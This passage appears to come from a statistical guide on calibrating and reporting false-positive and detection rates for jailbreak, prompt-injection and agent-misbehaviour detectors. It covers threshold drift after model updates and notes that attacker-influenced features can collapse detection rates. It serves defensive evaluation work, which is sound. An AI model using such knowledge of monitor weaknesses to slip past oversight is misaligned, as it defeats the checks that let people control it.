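The conformal guarantee of a 1% false-positive rate needs only 99 benign prompts, but 95% confidence in that rate took 299. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may be too low to keep the rate at 1%.

If many developers each set a threshold on their own 200 prompts, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, about 45% of them would end up with a true rate above 5%, even though the average over all of them would be just under 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a company that has paid for one expensive set of clean data. The guarantee is an average over many imaginary companies with different data, so it may be of little use to this one.

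Processing more traffic does not average the error out, because every new prompt is compared with the same threshold. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to detect when a stream of attacks no longer resembles known ones, and warns that the guarantee covers a single prompt and not a whole stream. Bates and colleagues showed that two benign inputs scored against the same n calibration scores have p-values with a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 200 calibration prompts the correlation is only about 0.005, but its effect on the total number of flags grows with traffic. Among 10,000 benign prompts, a developer should expect about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 155 rather than the 22 it would be if the prompts were independent.

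A developer who wants more assurance can choose a stricter threshold. With 200 calibration prompts, being 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 5% requires flagging only prompts that score above the fifth-highest calibration score, instead of the tenth-highest. The false positive rate then averages 2.5%, about half of what is allowed, and the detector misses any attacks that score between the two thresholds. Bates and colleagues provide adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for every target rate at once, but using them means missing some additional attacks.

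### Which assumption failed

The conformal rule would not have fixed the thresholds set on Dolly. For 200 instructions and a 5% target, it raises the threshold by only one calibration score, which is far too little to bring 27.2% down to 5%. Its proof assumes that a new prompt's score is equally likely to take every position among the calibration scores, and this was not true of ToxicChat prompts. For MTK on one of the models, more than a quarter of them scored above the 95th percentile of the Dolly scores.

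MTK's bank contains some Dolly instructions, but as long as none of them is a calibration prompt, the calibration prompts are still exchangeable with unseen Dolly instructions. That is why the rate on unseen Dolly instructions was close to 5%. A test on held-out data from the same dataset therefore confirms that the developer computed the percentile correctly, but it can't show that real traffic is different.

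The same thing has happened with other kinds of detector. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for 5% false positives on the training split of UnsafeBench, using two ways of scoring images with seven models. The two methods averaged 5.1% and 6.0% false positives on the UnsafeBench test split, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. Rates can also fall. One Llama threshold that gave 5.0% in training gave only 1.1% on new data, so it was higher than the 5% target required.

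A calibration result with no false positives can be especially misleading. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examined guardrails for AI agents that work by comparing texts. A threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies in calibration later flagged 15 of 192 new ones from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The rule of three would put the rate at no more than 1.6%, but it too assumes exchangeability, and the new replies came from different request templates and source formats. For the first model, the higher threshold also reduced the real positives caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

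A harmless request can be blocked for its topic alone. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmful requests and harmless ones about the same subjects. At thresholds set on other data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests, even though the rate of false blocking was low on one benign benchmark.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If a developer knows how the calibration set differs from real traffic, the conformal rule can correct for it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version in which each calibration score gets a weight

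w(x) = share of inputs like x in the new traffic / share of inputs like x in the calibration set

and the threshold is a percentile of the weighted scores. Their example is a medical system with equal numbers of infants and adults in its calibration data, for a hospital where only 5% of patients are infants.

Suppose 1,000 calibration prompts consist of 900 written instructions and 100 chat messages, while 90% of the real traffic is chat. Each chat message gets a weight of 9 and each instruction a weight of 1/9. The weighted scores then have the right mix, but the 100 chat messages do nearly all the work. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

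(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which comes to about 123 here. The developer has a threshold for the right traffic with the precision of 123 prompts instead of 1,000, and for a 1% target that is very few.

Weighting the Dolly instructions also can't supply the kinds of prompts they lack, such as the misspelled, half-finished or deliberately provocative messages that people type into chatbots. And for free text, the weights are hard to estimate unless the difference between the calibration prompts and the real ones is something countable, such as language or length. Collecting a few thousand prompts from the service is usually simpler.

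### Comparing a prompt with rewordings of itself

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) describes another approach, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, which doesn't need a representative calibration set. It assumes that a benign prompt is exchangeable with paraphrases of itself, so the prompt's score should be equally likely to hold any rank among their scores. The method uses this to set a separate threshold for each prompt.

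Punjabi first tested five widely used classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation model, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of them. The prompts came from XSTest and a hard subset of OR-Bench, which both collect harmless prompts that look harmful, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be much lower.

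The new thresholds reduced false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but they also cut detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Detection rates had ranged from 36% to 100%. With the new thresholds, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the requests, and the other four classifiers detected between 10% and 14%. Those four detection rates are about as low as the false positive rates, so the four classifiers may do little better than flagging prompts at random.

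The method itself may explain this. A good classifier should give a harmful request and its paraphrases similarly high scores, so a threshold based on the paraphrases will usually be too high to flag the request. Calibrating on other people's benign prompts avoids this problem because a harmful request can score higher than all of them.

The number of paraphrases also limits how low the target can be. With m paraphrases, p cannot be below 1/(m + 1), so a target of 10% requires at least nine paraphrases and a target of 1% requires at least 99. The system has to generate and score all of them before it can answer. Punjabi also proposes a version for deployment that uses less compute and a fixed calibration set, but then the calibration prompts again have to resemble the traffic.

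## A fixed threshold after the model is updated: frozen probes

The detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested flagged too many of real users' prompts because the prompts had changed. A probe's threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same but a developer replaces the language model. The probe reads the model's activations, so every prompt gets a new score. Shire and Kim measured how this affects the two error rates when the probe and its threshold stay the same.

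### Sixteen updates, eighteen cells

The researchers trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold so that at most 1% of a set of benign prompts scored at or above it. That set had 1,000 prompts in the first phase of the study and 5,000 in the second. They then replaced the language model with a publicly released successor and scored the same prompts again. Because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on about ten scores, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

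A cell is one update tested on one dataset, either Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix. Both datasets contain harmful and harmless prompts. The first phase covers seven updates, two of them tested on both datasets. Six turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model, and the seventh replaces the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. The second phase covers nine updates: four new versions of chat models and five single steps of the training done after the base model is built.

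In the first phase, the false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cells. In the second, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in 1. These are some of the cells:

| Update | False positive rate, after / before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
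| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(The first four rows are from Aegis 2.0 and the last two from WildGuardMix.)

The largest rise was in the first row, where the average false positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits. A service that had flagged one benign prompt in 100 would now flag about one in seven. It would also catch twice as many attacks, so a developer who tracked only the detection rate would think the update was an improvement. Detection rose in all ten cells where false positives at least doubled.

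The last row is worse for safety. The threshold became so strict for the new model that detection halved. False positives also nearly disappeared, so users have no reason to complain about the change.

AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have noticed nothing. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe as unusable when its AUROC ended below 0.70. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update, storing the weights at lower precision caused a large drop in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. These criteria identify probes that no longer rank examples well, but none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells would count as stale under them, including the one with 15% false positives.

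Shire and Kim warn against comparing the two phases, because the input format changed between them as well as the type of update. The comparison therefore can't show that turning a base model into a chat model does more damage than a later update. In the first phase, both models received the bare prompt. In the second, chat models received it in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged activations over the user's words only. When Shire and Kim instead used the activations at the last position of the formatted prompt, no second-phase cell doubled and three at least halved. They also chose the layers afresh for that variant, so the reading position may not explain the whole difference. Still, even the direction of the drift seems to depend on details of the probe.

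The counts are also uncertain, because in four of the ten cells that doubled, the range over the 1,000 splits includes ratios below 2.

### A shift that leaves the ranking alone

Adding a constant to every score does not change which of two inputs scores higher, so the ROC curve and AUROC stay the same. It does change which inputs reach a fixed threshold, which moves the classifier to a different point on the curve. In the toy scores, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of attacks and flags 10% of benign inputs. If an update adds 5 to every score, the same threshold catches 90% and flags 30%, as a threshold of 9 did before the update.

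If benign scores are Gaussian, a threshold for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. After an update that raises every score by d standard deviations, the false positive rate is

F = 1 − Φ(2.33 − d)

With d at 1.3, this is 1 − Φ(1.03), or 15%. The same calculation for other shifts and targets gives:

| Shift in standard deviations | Target 0.1% | Target 1% | Target 5% |
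|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.23% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 3.7% | 15% | 37% |

A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to double or halve a 1% false positive rate. The same shift changes the rate by a larger factor when the target is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by about 5 and a 0.1% rate by about 18. In Shire and Kim's results, the Mistral update that multiplied false positives by 17.4 at a 1% target multiplied them by 5.2 at a 5% target. At the 5% target, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells.

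A looser target isn't necessarily safer, though. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more after the update than sampling error had made it miss before. On Aegis 2.0, it did for 2 of 7 updates at a 1% target and for 6 of 7 at a 5% target. They don't know why the two measures disagree.

A shift is also much easier to repair than a loss of signal. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) constructed scores with each problem. Under a pure shift, AUROC did not change, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when Varshney weakened the signal instead. To tell the two problems apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts.

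The real updates preserved most of the signal. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also applied old probes to new models. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.053. Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused. However, at their default threshold, which Tsatsos had not set for any target rate, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so whether to keep the threshold is a separate decision.

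The content of an update seems to matter more than its length. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 with general instructions and about 10 with one of the safety datasets, on average over the layers. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4 and 4.6. Each figure comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training may move benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

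### Two moments of the benign scores

An update can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together. If the benign mean rises by half a standard deviation, a 1% rate becomes 3.4%, but if the scores also spread out by a fifth, it becomes 6.4%. Shire and Kim's two-moment model includes both changes. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign test scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model moves each old score x to

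μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. The question is whether this gives about the same change in false positives as the update really caused.

Before any second-phase test scores existed, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model's estimate would be within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in at least 80% of cases. They tested this on 63 cells, the nine second-phase updates at seven layers each. The estimate was within that factor in 57 of them, or 90.5%. A version of the model that used only the shift in the mean was within it in 73.0%.

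Many of those cells were easy to predict because the false positive rate had hardly moved. Predicting no change would have been right within a factor of 1.5 in 41 of the 63 cells, or 65%. In the 22 cells where the rate moved by more than that, the two-moment model was right within the same factor in 17, or 77.3%, and the shift alone in 9. In the first phase, counting every tested layer, the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 of 156 cells. The two-moment model was right within that factor in 103 of those 120 and the shift alone in only 32, so the change in spread clearly matters.

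Shire and Kim say that the model explains the change but does not forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the same prompts whose false positive rate the model reproduces. A developer could have counted the flags on those prompts directly. The result is useful because it shows that an update mostly moves and stretches the distribution of benign scores without changing its shape much.

The mean and standard deviation were nearly useless for NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity filter because a minority of very high scores inflated both. They are more useful for probe scores, probably because each score is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, averaged over the prompt, with no exponential or ratio to produce extremely high values. Converting the scores to probabilities would undo this advantage by crowding most benign scores near zero.

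The mean also has a simpler use here, since it only tracks how far the scores have moved. The threshold was set at a percentile from the start. The model keeps the shape of the old scores, so they need not be exactly Gaussian. In 8 of the 9 first-phase cells, the 99th percentile of the updated benign scores was further out than it would be for Gaussian scores.

### Checks that need no new labels

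To forecast the rate on other prompts, a developer can take the means and standard deviations from the stored calibration prompts. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check compares two Gaussian tails at the frozen threshold t:

G = [ 1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁) ] / [ 1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀) ]

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. A Gaussian formula usually underestimates the rate for these scores, but it does so both before and after the update, so much of the error should cancel in the ratio.

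Shire and Kim compared this check with four others on the 156 first-phase cells. They call a cell damaged if its false positive rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or halved. An average split had about 103 damaged cells.

| Check | Damaged cells caught | Sound cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts at or above t | 93.6% | 88.6% |
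| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |

The AUROC check also needs labelled harmful prompts from before the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any difference between the old and new benign scores, including differences in the middle of the distribution that leave prompts far from the threshold. That is probably why it raises an alarm on almost half of the sound cells.

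Average thresholded confidence, a method for predicting a model's accuracy without labels, misses more than half of the damaged cells at the cut-off used. But it ranks damaged cells above sound ones slightly better than G does (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so it might have been the better check at a different cut-off. This comparison of drift detectors therefore has the same weakness as comparing safety classifiers at one badly placed threshold.

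Counting the flags on the stored prompts before and after the update is the simplest check and does about as well as G. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, however, there are only about ten flags before the update to compare against. G uses all 1,000 scores, which should help when the stored set is small, but it assumes a shape for the tail. A developer can run both checks in the same pass.

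The pooled results also include some poor ones. For the Qwen2.5 update, G caught only about one in three damaged layers, and for the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it raised an alarm on two of the three sound layers. The 156 cells come from seven updates, with many layers each, so they amount to far fewer than 156 independent tests. A developer should treat "no alarm" as a reason to postpone a closer look, and should have enough benign prompts for one.

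### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has moved, the developer can reset the threshold by running the stored benign prompts through the new model and taking the 99th percentile of their new scores. This requires the prompts themselves, because their old scores are of no use, but no new labels or retraining. The developer can do it before deploying the new model.

In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the false positive rate, averaged over many splits, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single developer with 1,000 prompts could still easily end up with a true rate of 0.6% or 1.5% because of sampling error.

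Resetting does not restore the old detection rate. These are the two Mistral cells from the first phase:

| | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| Detection rate, WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

In both cells, the old probe detects somewhat less on the new model than on the old one at the same false positive rate, although its AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In the other seven cells, detection after the reset was close to the old rate or above it. A developer who finds a loss like Mistral's has to retrain the probe or accept more false positives.

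A developer without stored prompts might try to keep the share of flagged traffic constant instead. Shire and Kim tested a version of this that works well, at 0.98 to 1.09 times the target, as long as the share of harmful prompts in the traffic stays the same. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, the probe detects 40% of it, and 1% of benign prompts are flagged. The flag rate is then 1.39%. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic and the flag rate stays fixed, the probe can flag at most 1.39/5, or 28%, of them, even if it flags nothing else. When Shire and Kim made that change, the threshold rose and detection on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

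Mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones can restore a probe's AUROC without restoring its false positive rate. Duan fitted such a map on unlabelled prompts. For all 111 probes that needed repair, it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map and kept the old threshold. With the more flexible map, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells of each phase. With the other, which only rotates and recentres the activations, it was off by that much in six cells in one phase and four in the other. After a repair like this, the developer still has to measure the false positive rate and will often have to reset the threshold.

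Resetting the threshold is awkward when several systems depend on the score, since each has its own threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) solves this by converting raw scores to a scale with a fixed meaning. A threshold of 0.3 on this scale always corresponds to a 1% false positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. With each release, the developer refits the conversion on benign scores, and everyone else keeps their thresholds. On legitimate card transactions held out from fitting, the 1% threshold flagged 1.02% and the 0.1% threshold flagged 0.10%.

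The strictest level on the scale determines how many benign examples each refit needs. As with a single threshold, how precisely a level can be estimated depends on how many scores lie above it, and the strictest level has the fewest.

The stored prompts must be trustworthy, since they alone determine the new threshold. They should also resemble current traffic, and it helps to keep a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false positive rate rose by only 17%, a change that none of the checks in the table is designed to detect. But the same probe with the same threshold flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound harmful.

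## What a report of the two rates should contain

After the Phi update, reporting only the overall false positive rate would have hidden its jump on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Other omissions can be just as misleading, and most take a sentence or a few numbers to fix.

### The threshold and the rule that set it

The report should state the threshold, because nobody else can reproduce the two rates without it. It should also give the rule used to choose the threshold, so that readers can tell whether a rate is a measurement or a consequence of that rule. For example, the detection of 49 of 50 suffix attacks by NVIDIA's filter is a consequence of its rule. The report should also say whether the system flags scores equal to the threshold, because this can change both rates.

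The threshold rule is incomplete without the size of the calibration set. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer's processes, files and network connections for signs of an attack. Some of these systems set the threshold at the highest score from a benign validation period. The amount of validation data then determines the expected false positive rate, by the 1/(n + 1) rule for a maximum, whether or not the developer intended it. When Moon and colleagues reduced the validation data for one model, without changing the model or its test scores, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

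The threshold rule in a paper may also differ from the one in its code. The paper on MAGIC, one of the systems, describes a threshold based on the benign false positive rate, but the released code sets the threshold to reach a chosen recall on the test data.

### Separate data for choosing and for measuring

If a developer tries several versions of a classifier on the test set and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. Suppose ten versions each have a true detection rate of 60%, and the developer tests each one on 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the top-scoring version will catch 67 or 68 attacks on average.

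Moon and colleagues measured this effect on two intrusion detection systems, each tested on two computers. For each of the four combinations, they trained 40 models and saved every model at seven points during training. They then compared reporting the saved version that scored best on the labelled test data with reporting the last one. The score was attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found. Using the last version lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. The largest drop was from 0.755 to 0.423.

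Training may have gone on too long, so that an earlier version would have been better for every model. To check, they chose each model's version by the average test scores of the other 39 models. The results were within 0.04 of the last version's, so most of the gap came from picking the luckiest version of each model. The better system on each computer stayed the same, so the gap would not have misled a reader who only wanted to know which system was better. Moon and colleagues inspected nine released implementations and found that four used test labels to select what they reported.

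Setting the threshold on the test set is a milder version of the same problem. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a 1% false positive rate and acknowledges that picking each threshold on the benign test data favours the detectors. One of the test sets had 585 benign texts, so each detector could flag at most five of them. Even if those texts were independent, the true false positive rate at such a threshold could be from about 0.4% to 2%.

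A report should also name the sources of the detector's training data. One of the detectors, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. None of the attack texts in the BIPIA test were in those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. Removing duplicates would not have revealed this similarity.

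### A false positive rate for each benign source

Benign sources can differ even more than Dolly and ToxicChat did. Liu found that one of ProtectAI's detectors flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in a second test of agents. A tool output is the text an agent gets back when it uses a tool, for example to search a calendar or change a password. An average of these rates would describe only a service that receives the same mix of texts.

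The report should also specify what each rate counts, such as tool outputs or whole tasks. In AgentDojo, flagging 30.1% of tool outputs would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, because a task has about 3.5 outputs on average and a single flag can stop it. Someone choosing a detector for an agent probably cares more about the share of tasks stopped.

A report should give the counts behind its percentages. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on a new safety classifier, gives both percentages and counts for harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. A rate of 0.88% on that set is one prompt out of about 113, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.8%.

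### Calculating the interval

Suppose a classifier flags x of n benign prompts, so the measured rate is p = x/n. The Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, instead solves two equations:

P(x or fewer flags, if the true rate is p_upper) = 2.5%

P(x or more flags, if the true rate is p_lower) = 2.5%

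Most statistics packages can solve them. The handbook from NIST works through a sample of 20 items with four defects, for which the 90% interval runs from 7.1% to 40%. These are the 95% intervals for 500 benign prompts:

| Flagged | Measured rate | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0.05% to 1.44% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0.33% to 2.32% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.09% to 3.64% | 0.96% to 3.65% |

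The top and bottom rows match the linear probe and MTK in the 1% test by Tehabsim and colleagues, and their intervals overlap.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small rates, and with no flags it gives an interval of zero width. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time if the prompts are independent, so it suits a developer who wants to show that a limit has been met. The Wilson interval is usually narrower, but for some true rates it contains the true rate slightly less than 95% of the time.

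It helps to name the method used to calculate an upper bound, because different methods can give different bounds for the same data. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against requests for data that a user has no right to see, reports no false positives among 1,732 requests and an upper bound of 0.22%. That bound matches the Wilson formula. The rule of three gives 0.17%, mainly because it allows a 5% risk that the true rate is above the bound, instead of 2.5%.

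### Prompts written from one template

Both intervals assume independent prompts, so they are too narrow when many prompts are variations on the same text. If each template produced m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same template, the effective sample size is

n* = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, from Statistics Canada's journal, replaces n with the effective sample size, n*, in the Wilson calculation. For 500 prompts from 50 templates, ten from each, with ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size is 91. If the classifier flags five of the 500 prompts, this change widens the interval from 0.4%–2.3% to 0.2%–5.8%.

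A developer who doesn't know ρ can resample whole templates by drawing 50 at random, allowing repeats, keeping all the prompts from each, and calculating the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) did this with 117 groups of related AgentDojo tasks instead of treating 2,686 recordings of agents as independent. The method fails when there are no flags, because every resample then has a rate of zero. The developer can then use a bound that takes the number of templates as the sample size.

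### When the labels are wrong

The mislabelled examples among the false positives of NVIDIA's filter were apparently jailbreaks, which the filter had been right to flag. With such labels, the measured false positive rate is really a flag rate. If a share m of the supposedly benign prompts are attacks, it equals

(1 − m) · F + m · D

where F is the true false positive rate and D is the detection rate on those attacks.

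Suppose 0.5% of the prompts labelled benign are actually attacks, and the classifier flags 80% of them. A threshold with a true false positive rate of 1% will then have a measured rate of about 1.4%. If the developer raises the threshold until the measured rate is 1%, the true rate falls to about 0.6%, assuming the classifier still flags about 80% of the mislabelled attacks. The classifier then misses some attacks it would have caught at a true rate of 1%.

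With the same labels and a target of 0.1%, catching a fifth of the mislabelled attacks produces all the false positives the target allows. If the mislabelled attacks resemble other attacks, any threshold that meets the target misses at least four in five attacks.

Label errors also inflate the measured false positive rate more for a classifier that catches more attacks. Suppose 0.5% of the prompts labelled benign are really attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and has a true false positive rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of 0.95%. One that catches only 30%, with a true rate of 0.7%, would measure 0.85% and wrongly look like the safer choice for ordinary users. The effect is probably small for NVIDIA's filter, since correcting for 0.5% mislabelled prompts would only lower its rate from 7.44% to about 7.3%.

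As with WildChat, checking the flagged prompts is enough to correct the rate. Readers who know the classifier flagged a prompt may be too ready to call it an attack, so it is better to mix in some unflagged prompts and hide the scores. If the developer later lowers the threshold, someone has to read the newly flagged prompts as well.

The choice of labels can matter more than the choice of detector. Moon and colleagues scored the same MAGIC alarms against two published lists of attack targets and found a precision of 94.4% with one list and below 0.1% with the other. Another system, ThreaTrace, had a precision of 93.8% under a scoring rule that gives credit for alarms near a labelled item, but only seven of its 994 alarms were on labelled items. A report should therefore name the label set and its version, and define what counts as a detection.

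### Detection for each attack family

An average detection rate depends on the mix of attacks, as the DrAttack and SAA results showed. In Liu's breakdown of the BIPIA injections, a detector called Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that try to change how a model answers the user's own question, but only 16% of those that try to make generated code do something harmful.

The report should also give intervals for small families. On Llama-2, MTK caught 14 of the 19 prompts (74%) in the smallest family that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, with a Wilson interval of 51% to 88%. They point out that such intervals apply only to the families tested, not to new kinds of attack.

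Detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on. They therefore describe their detection rates as shares of attack prompts caught, not of harmful answers prevented.

### Whether attackers could adapt

Liu calls the detection rates in that study upper bounds, because none of the attacks adapted to the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked or misbehaving agents, and only one had tested them against attackers who adapt.

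They also showed that a detection rate can fall sharply when one property of the recordings changes, and an attacker can influence that property. One detector's rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% at the same threshold, and another's fell from 68.2% to zero. They didn't test whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent, so these figures show a weakness in the scores but not that an attack could evade detection and still work.

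A report should state what the attackers knew about the classifier, whether they could see its scores or only refusals, and how long they had. Ten hours of attempts by people who saw only refusals is much weaker evidence than a month of attempts by people who had a copy of the classifier. If nobody tried to adapt their attacks to the classifier, the report should state that too.

### From the two rates to precision

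Someone who has to review flagged prompts wants to know how many of them will be attacks. That share is the precision. With π as the share of attacks in the traffic,

precision = π · D / ( π · D + (1 − π) · F )

NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity filter has a detection rate of 31.19% and a false positive rate of 7.44%. On a million prompts of which 1,000 are attacks, it would flag 312 of the attacks and about 74,300 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so only about one in 240 flagged prompts would be an attack.

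The table compares this with an imaginary filter that catches the same share of attacks but flags only 0.1% of benign prompts:

| Attacks in traffic | Precision at 7.44% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.1% | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.42% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.042% | 3.0% |

Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the pattern clearer:

odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = π/(1 − π) · D/F

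A flag from NVIDIA's filter multiplies the odds of an attack by 4.2, and a flag from the imaginary filter multiplies them by 312. Catching every attack without reducing false positives would help much less. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, it would raise the precision of NVIDIA's filter only to one in 75.

Precision, like F1, depends on the share of attacks in the test set. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the studies varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. About half of their test set was attacks, so these rates give a precision of 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same rates would give a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack detected.

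A report should give precision at more than one base rate, even if the first is described as realistic. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, reports a precision of about 60% for one detector when 8.1% of behaviour is rogue, a rate it calls realistic. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 1.7%.

Precision also depends on the kind of benign input. The detector with a precision of 7.6% flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if the rest were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all suspicious-looking. Developers rarely know the real base rate or the exact mix of benign sessions, so it is best to report precision for several base rates and state the false positive rate used.

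### Several detectors at once

If a system flags a prompt whenever any of its detectors flags it, the system has more false positives than each detector alone. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined three signals this way for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Each signal was set to flag 5% of benign queries, and the three together flagged about 14%.

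The total can never exceed the sum of the separate rates, since adding them counts a query twice if two signals flag it. This is the union bound:

F_any ≤ F₁ + F₂ + F₃

A report should give the measured rate for the whole system, because readers can't work it out from the rates of the separate detectors. If three detectors each flag 5% of queries, adding their rates gives 15%. The total would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, if the detectors were independent, and only 5% if they all flagged the same queries.

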